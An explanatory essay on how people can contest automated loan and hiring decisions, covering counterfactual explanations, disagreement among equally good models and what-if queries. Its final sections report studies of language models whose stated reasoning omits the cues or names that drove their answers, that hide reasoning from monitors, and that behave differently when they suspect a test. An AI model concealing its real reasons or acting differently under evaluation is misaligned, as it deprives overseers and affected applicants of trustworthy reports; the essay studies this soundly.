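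When an anchor and a correct reason rule lead to opposite decisions, some similar cases may meet the conditions of both. If the share of such cases exceeds the anchor's failure rate, the model must decide at least one of them wrongly. In the counterexample, the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, while a correct rule requires refusing everyone below 0.5. The model therefore wrongly approves someone at 0.49, but rightly approves the person in question, at 0.55.

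That person falls outside the reason rule. If a correct rule did cover someone and required the opposite decision, it would show that the decision was wrong, and the person would not need an anchor. Rules that reliable are hard to find. For example, a very high salary may seem enough to justify a loan, but the applicant may also have heavy debts.

### Starting a review and reversing a decision

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the information an explanation provides. Information meets the triggering standard if it is enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the less demanding triggering standard, so a person only has to show a serious possibility of error. They also count correcting, reconsidering or rerunning a decision as ways of revoking it.

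One of their cases involves a real applicant, Kyle Behm, an American engineering student with bipolar disorder. In 2012 he applied online for hourly jobs at seven companies, and all of them turned him down. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, he had done similar work before. An employee of the supermarket chain Kroger told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, which suggested he might ignore customers when upset. His father, a lawyer, filed discrimination charges with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* reports that the commission added the complaints against Kroger and the pet shop chain PetSmart to an existing investigation.

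Huang and Grote take Behm's case from Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). They argue that he can say the companies rejected him because of the test only if one counterfactual is true: with a better test score, he would have got an interview. Even then, he must also show that his disorder lowered the score and that it does not affect his work. He could cite his earlier jobs, where he says the disorder was never an issue. Another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual might have no such record.

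An employee's remark gave Behm enough information to bring his charges without a counterfactual explanation, even though it did not establish that a better score would have got him hired.

Huang and Grote also imagine a patient, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not have been at high risk if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue, so diet is a reasonable feature for the model to use. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. He can argue that the pattern does not apply to him, and that he is probably among the 5% of people whom a model with 95% accuracy misclassifies.

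This argument is good enough to start a review but not to decide its outcome, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. Yaojun has shown that one pattern behind the prediction does not fit him, but the prediction may still be right. He also needs to know a lot about nutrition and his illness to make the argument.

In another invented case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt is too high relative to her income. The bank may have mistyped a figure, used an old record or applied the wrong formula. If it tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can calculate her own ratio and see that she already qualifies. As with the applicant whose lender has an outdated debt on file, this works only if the explanation happens to mention the feature the lender got wrong.

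Huang and Grote think it would be easier for the bank to show people their records and ask them to confirm the details. This would catch a mistyped figure more reliably than a counterfactual would. But to catch a wrong formula, the bank would also have to show Aisha the ratio it calculated, since the debt and income on file could both be correct.

### When the ground itself is forbidden

Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting a decision when they involve an inadmissible feature, one that the law or the decision maker's own rules forbid as a ground for the decision. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model rejected but would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year is the smaller change by the employer's distance measure, but Huang and Grote argue that Kenji can rely on the counterfactual about race.

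Their reason is that the smallest change depends on how someone chose to measure similarity, and that choice has no bearing on whether race made a difference to Kenji's application. Even if race was not the main reason for the rejection, it is enough that changing only his race would have changed the decision, provided this dependence is robust enough to justify a review.

The counterfactual Kenji needs to show that the decision was wrong would be useless to him as advice. Inadmissible features are mostly ones that people cannot easily change, so one counterfactual will seldom serve both purposes.

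A counterfactual that changes race together with something else is harder to interpret. In Wachter and colleagues' example, the counterfactuals that changed race for the two Black law students also raised their exam scores. The closest counterfactual contains no needless changes, so race must have mattered to the prediction, but changing race alone might not have been enough. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, even though they explained predictions from the same network.

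This test also works only for features that the model receives. Behm had not told Kroger about his diagnosis, and Model A does not receive an applicant's age. Anyone who thinks Model A's points for years in the job are unfair to young people would therefore need other evidence.

### The number of combinations to check

Several inadmissible features can change a decision together even if none of them would change it alone. Huang and Grote describe a woman who isn't white and whom a model rejects. The model would still have rejected her if she had been white or a man, but would have accepted her if she had been both. This could happen if the model added five points for being white and five for being a man, and she was ten points short. Ruling out discrimination therefore means checking every combination of these features.

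With n yes/no features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, or 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten. Features with more than two possible values add more. Huang and Grote conclude that it takes few resources to produce one counterfactual but many to produce the number that may be needed to contest a decision.

If a model adds up points for each feature, one test with every inadmissible feature set to its most favourable value is enough. If that does not change the decision, no other combination of values for those features will. This does not hold for models in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

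A more general method starts from the facts that were enough for the decision. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) treats a decision as biased if changing only protected features, such as race, would change it. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. If every sufficient reason includes a protected feature, the decision is biased. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) explains that a computer can extract all these reasons in compact form if the model is a suitable logical circuit, in time proportional to the circuit's size. An examiner with full access to such a model can therefore find the reasons despite the exponential number of combinations, but a rejected applicant would still have to ask about the combinations one by one. Large neural networks do not come in this form.

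The same approach shows how a model can be biased even when its decision about a particular person is not. In one example, a model's decision to admit an applicant called Lisa has two sufficient reasons. One is her good grades together with an unprotected feature, and the other is her good grades together with her rich hometown. A poorer hometown would not have changed her result, so the decision about her is unbiased. But the model would treat some other applicants differently only because of where they come from, and a counterfactual that changed only Lisa's hometown would not reveal this. Huang and Grote likewise separate one person's complaint from a claim about a whole group, since proving one does not prove the other.

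### How far the two accounts conflict

The two papers differ less on wrong predictions and wrong data than their conclusions suggest. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning a decision, while Huang and Grote ask what would justify reviewing it. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an error in a similar case may be a starting point for a challenge, and Huang and Grote are themselves pessimistic about counterfactuals given to people without further help. Both teams want people to be able to put their own questions to the model.

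The difference matters more for inadmissible features. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside and consider only whether a decision fits the evidence about repayment. If race helps to predict repayment, a decision that uses it can be epistemically correct in their sense and still be unacceptable. Their theorems therefore do not apply to Kenji's complaint, which is that race made a difference at all, not that the prediction was wrong. Their conclusion that explanations alone cannot enable people to overturn decisions goes further than their proofs, which do not cover this kind of case.

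Even so, proving that race made a difference does not always get a person the loan. Wachter and colleagues note that using a protected feature may be legally justified. Removing the feature may not help the person either. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 40, and its model adds ten points for white applicants. An applicant who scores 30 without the bonus can truthfully say that the lender would have approved her if she were white. If the lender removes the bonus, she still scores 30 and is refused again. Suppose instead that the model subtracts ten points because of an applicant's race, and he scores 40 on everything else. He would receive the same explanation, but removing the penalty would get him the loan.

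## What other evidence can overturn a decision

An applicant who believes the lender has misjudged her chance of repaying needs evidence about her own case. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender should, by its own standards, reverse a refusal if equally good models disagree about the applicant, if it holds wrong information about her, or if it left out information that would change the decision. They support each ground with a theorem whose assumptions may not hold.

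### Disagreement among equally good models

Models A and B refuse the applicant and Model C approves her. Suppose the lender picked one of the three at random. Nobody knows whether it should lend to her, but if it should, two of the three models are wrong about her, and if it shouldn't, one of them is. The chance of picking a model that is wrong about her is therefore at least one third. In general,

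chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse),

provided the lender has recorded her features correctly.

This is a probability over random choices of model, not the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. If the lender is right not to lend to her, the whole third comes from Model C's error, and Model A's refusal is correct. The bound also never exceeds one half, so it cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. A low bound doesn't show that the refusal was right, either. If 99 of 100 models refuse someone who would be a good borrower by the lender's standard, the bound is 1%, but 99 of the models are wrong.

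With only a few models, the estimate tends to be too low. Suppose half of the possible models approve an applicant and half reject them, so the true bound is 50%. Three models drawn at random all give the same decision a quarter of the time, and the estimate is then zero. Otherwise they split two to one and the estimate is one third, so the average estimate is 25%.

The result also depends on who chooses the models. A lender could train 100 near-copies of Model A and report that they all agree. An expert working for the applicant could search for an accurate model that approves her, which is how Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the models drawn at random from the plausible, high-performing ones, without regard to the affected person's features. Applicants rarely have the records needed to train their own models, so the lender would usually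 have to train them.

Disagreement between models would not help many people contest a decision. Singh and Castillo compared 78 scoring models on 1,881 people who left Catalan prisons in 2019, and all the models gave the same result for nearly 70% of them. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold. If two models put a loan applicant's chance of repaying at 49% and 51%, their estimates barely differ, and the lender loses little whichever way it decides. Estimates of 10% and 90% are a much better reason to review her case individually.

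A bound of one third seems a good reason for a review, but reversing the refusal without a review requires a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt. Singh and Castillo propose such a rule, which gives each prisoner the lowest risk that any good model assigns. They call it a "built-in appeal" because it automatically grants what a successful objection would have obtained. They base it on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

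In their test, this policy wrongly rated 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend as likely to reoffend, compared with 43% for their basic scoring models. It missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the basic models. The tool now in use misses 84.3% of them. No comparable principle applies to a private lender, which would pay for the extra defaults itself.

### Wrong information

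The theorem about wrong data assumes that the model makes the correct decision for whatever features it receives. If a person can prove that her recorded features are wrong, and the model decides differently on her true features, then the original decision was wrong, because the model's decision on the true features is correct by assumption. A lender that rejected this assumption would have to question the model it relies on.

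The applicant who paid off half her debt has a case of this kind, since Model A approves her at her true debt of 10. Her case is stronger than the theorem requires, because Models B and C also approve her, with 41 and 47 points. Correcting the record removes the disagreement between the models, so she doesn't have to defend the choice of Model A. If she had paid off only 5,000, Model A would have given her 35 points, and the error would not have been a reason to reverse its decision.

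Freiesleben and colleagues list other ways records can be wrong. A credit history may contain the same entry twice, or a lender may attach a court judgment to the wrong person because two people share a name. Applicants usually know only the information they entered themselves, so they need to see the rest before they can correct it.

### Overlooked information

A correct model with correct data can still leave out important evidence. If a professor suspects that a machine wrote a student's essay, the student can produce early drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. A program that analyzes only the submitted text can't take any of this into account.

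Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering further evidence does not increase the expected number of wrong decisions, meaning decisions that do not fit what the person actually did or goes on to do. The theorem assumes that the decision maker knows the true probabilities both with and without the new evidence.

Suppose that 100 people have the same recorded features and 45 of them would repay. With a threshold of 50%, the lender refuses them all and makes 45 mistakes. Now suppose 30 of them can show a signed contract for a better-paid job, and 24 of those 30 would repay. Of the other 70, 21 would repay. A lender that considers the contracts approves the 30 and refuses the 70. It makes 27 mistakes, of which 6 are defaults and 21 are mistaken refusals.

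The theorem is guaranteed to hold only when the threshold is one half. Suppose a default costs a lender four times as much as turning away a good borrower, so the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. It approves 100 people who each have an 85% chance of repaying, and 15 of them default. Further evidence shows that 50 of the 100 are certain to repay and the other 50 have a 70% chance. The lender now refuses the second 50, 35 of whom would have repaid. The evidence raises the number of mistakes from 15 to 35 but lowers their total cost, since 15 defaults cost as much as turning away 60 good borrowers.

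The assumption that the probabilities are known is a bigger problem in practice. A lender rarely has a model that can estimate how much a job contract should count, so the applicant has to argue for its importance and the two sides negotiate. Applicants will also submit only what helps them, whereas the theorem assumes that the lender learns the new facts about everyone, good or bad. Freiesleben and colleagues think decision makers should be most open to additional evidence when their model predicts poorly or its prediction for the person is very uncertain.

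### Whether an arbitrary refusal is unjustified

Disagreement between models might count against a refusal even if nobody can show it was a mistake. If Models A and C are equally accurate and the lender ended up with A because of a random seed, then the seed determined the outcome for this applicant. Black and colleagues conclude that accuracy cannot justify the refusal. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares developers who make such choices to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin.

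One reply is that an arbitrary decision may still be correct, as the judge's verdicts sometimes would be. But a court would set aside such a verdict even if the defendant were guilty, because defendants have a right to a reasoned judgment. The disagreement is therefore about whether loan applicants have a similar right.

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that applicants generally have no complaint against a lender just because its decision was arbitrary. The paper considers several meanings of "arbitrary". It cannot mean that the decision follows no rule, because an algorithm is a set of rules. If it means unpredictable, applicants may have a complaint, but only if the lender promised to use certain criteria or led people to rely on them. The most plausible meaning is that the method serves the lender's own aims badly. An applicant who complained about that would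 be claiming that the lender owes it to her to pursue its own profit efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty.

Creel and Hellman also consider the objection that a lender should treat like cases alike. Model A does so in one sense, since it applies the same formula to everyone. The objection could instead mean that two people who are equally likely to repay should get the same decision. Creel and Hellman answer that a model that fails to do this is just worse at its task, which is a complaint they have already rejected. They accept that refusing someone because of race wrongs that person, but they don't think it is wrong because it is arbitrary, since using race can even serve a lender's aims.

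This argument is most convincing for private lenders and employers. Creel and Hellman limit it to areas where no specific criteria govern the decision, and they exclude criminal justice. It would be much harder to apply to a welfare office that must pay everyone who meets the legal conditions. It also doesn't refute Freiesleben and colleagues, who appeal to standards the lender has already adopted. A lender that wants good borrowers has a reason to reconsider an applicant Model C approves, even if refusing to reconsider wouldn't wrong her.

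Another reply to the applicant is that the lender has to use some rule. If it switched to Model C, it would approve her but refuse someone who earns 20,000, has no debt and has been in the same job for four years. That person scores 40 under Model A and 32 under Model C, and would then have the same complaint. Choosing C would therefore be no less arbitrary than choosing A, but the lender doesn't have to refuse either of them, since it could lend to both.

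Human decision makers are inconsistent too. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, note that judges often disagree with each other about the same case, and with their own earlier decisions in similar cases. An applicant refused by one loan officer might therefore be approved by another. But Jain and colleagues do not consider this inconsistency a fair substitute for deliberate randomness, because social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups.

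The people affected seem to object less to disagreement between equally good models than to how organisations handle it. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 357 online workers in the United States about uses of AI such as detecting tumours and selecting people for tax audits. Learning that such models can disagree did not significantly change how fair participants found a system overall. They became slightly more doubtful about its decisions but slightly more willing to see it used.

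Participants then chose between two ways to handle a disagreement, over several pairs. They picked a human expert in about 80% of the pairs that offered one, and a random choice in only 28%. They also disliked keeping the original model's decision. Participants were never told that the models disagreed about them personally, and Meyer and colleagues expect that telling them would have lowered the ratings.

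### The same refusal everywhere

Creel and Hellman do see a moral problem when many organisations make the same arbitrary decision. If one employer has an odd dislike of some harmless trait, a candidate with that trait misses out on one job. If most employers use the same software and it penalises that trait, the candidate may find no job at all. Jain and colleagues cite a report that over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used hiring software from one supplier, HireVue.

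Breaking up a dominant supplier might not be enough, because different companies often train on the same data, and their models can then make the same mistakes. Creel and Hellman point to research on medical AI in the United States, where the training data came disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York. They argue that shutting someone out of a large part of working or financial life requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. Even a rule that serves each company's interests may not justify that exclusion.

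This argument gives the applicant little help against any one lender, since each has refused her only once. Creel and Hellman propose that each organisation draw one of several good models at random for every decision. If ten lenders all use Model A, they all refuse this applicant. If each draws independently from Models A, B and C, the chance that all ten refuse her is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. However, an applicant who really would default, and whom most good models rightly reject, would also almost certainly find a lender.

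Jain and colleagues defend lotteries with the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. When several people have a claim to something that only one can receive, a lottery gives each claim some weight. If two patients need the same kidney and would survive with probabilities of 51% and 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting it, although their claims are almost equal. Broome therefore favours a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds. Brad Hooker objects that this could give the kidney to a patient with almost no claim to it. To avoid this, Jain and colleagues would give some places directly to people with the strongest claims and hold a lottery only among those near the cutoff.

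They tested this on Swiss data about unemployed people, imagining a support programme with room for a quarter of them. When the places went to those with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of the places went to people who did stay unemployed for at least a year. Allocating half the places by lottery near the cutoff lowered this figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

Broome's argument depends on scarcity, so it suits jobs and training places better than loans, because a lender with enough money can approve everyone who meets its standard. Jain and colleagues also reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant separately, not in competition with others.

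### Letting people question the model

Of the three kinds of evidence, wrong data is the easiest for an applicant to find herself, if the lender lets her test the model. With a what-if query, she chooses an input and sees what the model would decide. Huang and Grote propose giving each decision subject a limited number of these queries. This limits the lender's choice of explanations and lets people use what they know about themselves. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, could have asked whether a better personality test score would have got him an interview, instead of being told that a PhD would have.

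When an applicant can make only a few queries, Huang and Grote suggest either testing the most plausible suspicions first or spreading the queries over different kinds of features, such as financial and demographic ones. Suppose the applicant with the outdated debt has five queries. A good first query would use her own details as she knows them, with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two years in the job. Model A approves, so the lender must have decided on different information. This one query checks all three features. If the model had refused her true details as well, she could have used the other four queries to look for a different problem.

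Queries test only the model in use, so they would not show that Model C approves her. They also cannot test information that the model has no feature for, such as a new job contract.

People may not know what to ask, either. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own life but not which part of it matters. Behm might never have connected his diagnosis with a personality test. Huang and Grote adopt the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's suggestion of providing case workers who know the model, the relevant law and earlier disputes. A case worker who learned of Behm's diagnosis and his good job reports could suggest asking about the test. Huang and Grote do not say who should employ the case workers. Case workers employed by the lender would have the same conflict of interest that the lender has when it selects explanations.

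Huang and Grote argue from invented and reported cases, and Freiesleben and colleagues use proofs and small examples, so neither work shows how often real appeals would succeed with this evidence. Success rates would also be hard to interpret. A high rate could mean that the decision maker makes many mistakes, or that only people with very strong cases appeal. A low rate could mean that the decisions are sound, or that people lack the evidence they need to win.

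### What it would cost

Enough answers reveal the model, as varied counterfactuals do, and possibly information about the people whose records trained it. Yes-or-no answers reveal less than scores, and a complex model takes far more queries to copy than Model A. Huang and Grote note that existing privacy methods work only if queries are limited, although a lower limit makes someone less likely to find the evidence she needs. A limit per person may not protect the lender, because applicants could pool their answers.

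People who understand a model can also game it. Huang and Grote expect privileged people to be better at this, so open access could increase inequality. Trained case workers cost money, and to help people effectively, they may need to know things the lender considers trade secrets.

Showing people how far equally good models disagree would burden the lender, which would have to train several models that all meet its standards of fairness and accountability, and answer everyone who submits additional evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decision maker cannot give people what they need to contest a decision, it may be questionable whether it should automate that decision at all. Huang and Grote are more cautious, accepting that cost, privacy and efficiency may count against their proposal in some settings. They leave open how much cost is tolerable.

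## Testing whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Some systems give their reasons in plain words, which seems to make what-if queries unnecessary. Suppose the lender replaces Model A with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The lender gives it each application as a written file and asks for a recommendation with reasons. The applicant's file contains her name, income of 40, debt of 20 and two years in the job. The model recommends a refusal and cites her debt.

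The lender could check a counterfactual from Model A by running the changed application through the model. The language model's reasons are more output, and nothing about how it produces them ensures that they match what drove the recommendation. So someone who needs a faithful explanation has to test them.

### Choosing a test that separates two accounts

The refusal and the stated reason fit two explanations. The model may treat a debt of 20 as too high for everyone, or only for people with names like this applicant's.

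| File | If only the debt matters | If the name decides whether the debt counts |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | refuse | refuse |
| Debt of 10, same name | approve | approve |
| Debt of 20, different name | refuse | approve |

Lowering the debt leads to approval under both accounts, so the counterfactual "a debt of 10 would have been enough" is true either way. Only a test that changes the name and nothing else can tell the two accounts apart. In general, a test gives evidence for one account over another only if they predict different outputs.

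Language models often give different answers to the same file, so each account of the model's reasons predicts a refusal rate. Suppose the model refuses her file 80% of the time. If only the debt matters, it should also refuse 80% of the time under another name. If the rival account predicts 50%, a single approval under the new name favours the rival by 2.5 to 1, and five approvals in ten runs favour it by about nine to one. A new name can also suggest a different sex, age or ethnicity, so further swaps would be needed to test which of these affects the decision.

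In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, character and age. When they swapped the sexes and kept everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of the explanations mentioned gender.

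### Inserting a cue

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One way to test this text is to add a cue to a question and check whether the cue appears in the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed the models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

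In Young's own version, the model first answers a multiple-choice question with no added cue. Young then adds a cue pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option and asks again. If the model switches to that option, the cue counts as having influenced the answer. A second language model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it openly relies on the cue.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Training that rewarded correct final answers increased disclosure modestly before the gains levelled off. When training instead taught a model to exploit the cues for reward, its reasoning disclosed them less than 2% of the time.

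Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download on 498 questions. Text cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning disclosed the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate varied by kind of cue and by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

| Cue | Disclosed when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
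| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data field lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

An applicant would probably see only the final answer. A rough keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A lender that keeps the chain of thought can therefore hold evidence that the applicant never sees.

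Disclosure rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, but Young's cues were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the company serving the model may have updated it between the tests. Even within Young's study, Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68.3% under one judging method and 98.9% under another. Comparing models is reasonable when they are tested with the same cues and the same judge, but a single rate is little help in deciding how far to trust a model.

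*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that leaving out a cue makes reasoning unfaithful, and warns that searching the text for mentions of the cue can mislead. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to a good argument for the suggested answer, and the chain of thought might report that argument correctly. This is a fair defence of an exam answer, but a poor one of a loan decision in which the applicant's name led the model to a good argument about her debt, because a different name would have led it to a different argument.

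OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* makes the more practical objection that faithfulness is unnecessary for most purposes, as long as someone reading the reasoning can identify the particular thing they are looking for, such as an attempt to cheat. Even by this lower standard, a reader looking for discrimination must be able to tell from the reasoning when a name made a difference.

Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot do the task without it, and such tasks are becoming rarer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. For earlier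 models, the limit was problems that would take about six minutes. Deciding on a loan file is probably much easier than a 40-minute problem, so such a model could reach its recommendation before writing anything about debt.

### Measuring how much each fact matters

A cue test shows whether reasoning discloses something that researchers planted. Matton and colleagues instead measure the influence of what is already in the question. They have a second language model list the facts in it, which they call concepts, and write versions in which one concept is different or missing. They then collect 50 answers to each version. The effect of a concept is the average, over its other possible values, of

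Σ P(y | changed) × ln [P(y | changed) / P(y | original)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. This is zero if the change makes no difference to how often the model gives each answer. They also record how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two lists, so it approaches 1 if the explanations mostly cite what has the largest effects. Because 50 answers give only a noisy estimate, a statistical model pools information across similar concepts and questions.

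Suppose the lender's model refuses the applicant 80% of the time. Halving her debt lowers the refusal rate to 20%, changing her name lowers it to 50%, and changing her years in the job makes no difference. The effects are 0.83 for the debt, 0.22 for the name and 0 for the years. If every explanation cites only the debt, the correlation between each factor's effect and how often it is cited is 0.97. The score is almost perfect even though the explanations omit her name, the only influence that would give her grounds for a complaint.

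Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The estimates are imprecise because there were so few questions. On the social questions, the plausible range for faithfulness is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, so the older model may not be more faithful. The individual cases are more informative than the scores. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.10 or less.

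*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the applicant's situation. It tested seven language models on 2,500 invented loan applications, as well as files about hiring and university admissions. Its program needs no list of suspected biases. A language model reads 30 of the files, suggests what might influence the decisions, and writes two versions of each file that differ only in that respect. The program then looks for pairs in which one version is approved and the other is not. It reports a hidden bias if, across these pairs, one version is approved significantly more often and the factor is mentioned in the stated reasoning for no more than 30% of them.

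One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version and approved the other. Its stated reason for the refusal was the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, but its stated reason for the approval was that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Overall, it approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and religion appeared in its reasoning in 12.4% of the pairs with different decisions. Five of the seven models favoured women on the loan task. The other hidden influences included good English and a formal tone, and the effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points.

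Differences this small can affect many people when a lender handles thousands of applications, but they prove little about any one applicant. A gap of 3.7 points could mean that one version did better in 193 of the 2,500 pairs and the other did better in 100. An applicant who finds that changing her stated religion reverses her refusal may be seeing chance variation, and she would need to run both versions many times to find out. About a third of the reported biases also have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

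Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by instructing a model to apply biases secretly. The program found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 biases that appeared openly in the model's reasoning. It can miss a bias that is falsely denied, because it counts a statement that a factor is irrelevant as disclosure. For example, the reasoning of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often included statements that demographic details were irrelevant to lending, and the program would drop such a case even if those details had changed the decision.

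### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

The applicant could also ask the language model what would have changed its recommendation. If it answers that a debt of 15 would have been enough, she can submit a file with that debt in a new conversation and see whether the model approves it. Researchers have used this check for some years. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had models edit a text as little as possible to reverse its sentiment, then tested whether the same models judged the edited text to have the opposite sentiment.

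Models are good at giving counterfactuals for their own predictions only when the change can be as large as they like. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models for counterfactuals to their predictions about people's incomes, and on average 97% of the answers were valid. Large changes make this easy, just as an income of a million and no debt would get almost anyone a loan. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, validity fell to 36%. Across all the models and datasets, only about 15% of the answers were the smallest change that worked. More capable models did no better, nor did models that reasoned for longer.

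An applicant seeking recourse should never rely on a language model's account of what would change its decision without submitting the changed file to check. If the decision stays the same, the model's description of its own decision boundary is wrong, but the applicant still doesn't know where the boundary is. If the decision changes, the applicant has one valid counterfactual, with the same limits as counterfactuals from other models. For example, lowering the debt in the file can change the decision even when the applicant's name also affects it.

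*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which covers ten open-weight models, also measures whether the edits change the words that people marked as important. Agreement with people makes an explanation more convincing, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. Most people would expect debt to matter in a loan decision, so an explanation that cites debt would score well on this measure even if the model had based its decision on the applicant's name.

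### Hidden reasons and bad reasons

Unfaithful explanations do not always hide misaligned reasoning. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two bake-sale volunteers was incompetent, a rich man checking the oven or a low-income man asking for help with measurements. GPT-4o almost always answered that the question could not be settled, citing its ambiguity. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. They suspect that safety training makes the model avoid judgements that could reflect a stereotype. GPT-4o's explanation left out the influence of the wealth information, but its developers may have wanted this behaviour.

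A reason can be unacceptable even if the model states it openly. In the admissions task, Grok's reasoning sometimes included an applicant's background as a point in their favour because it "adds diversity value". A university that forbids this ground would have to object to it. An unmentioned factor may also be legitimate, so Arcuschin and colleagues treat a hidden influence as something for people to examine.

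A test that finds no hidden influence rules out only the factors and combinations of factors it covered. Cue tests also use artificial prompts, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning with ordinary questions too, including arguments that justified an answer without mentioning a systematic bias behind it.

### When a model's reasoning treats the file as a test

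All these methods assume that a model treats a test file like any other. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments, in which people behave differently if they know the conditions of the study. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of the runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind this finding, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening.

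A model whose reasoning merely raises the possibility of a test may still treat a loan file normally. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The risk that a model will behave differently is therefore greater if the file makes the test's purpose obvious, for instance through a name strongly associated with one ethnic group in an otherwise bare application.

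There is also evidence that awareness of being tested affects what models do. Investigators at Anthropic examined audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 using tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked an internal sign of test awareness to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how far, or in which direction, this changed the behaviour. A model also may not mention the awareness in its written reasoning, so searching that text for words like "test" can miss affected runs.

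If the lender's model passes a name test under these conditions, names may have no effect on its decisions, or they may affect its decisions except in files it treats as tests. Testing more files of the same kind would not show which is true, because the model would make the same decisions either way. A better test would change the names on copies of real applications and send them through the lender's normal system, where nothing marks them as unusual. If the name changed decisions there but not in the original test, the lender would know that the original result was misleading.

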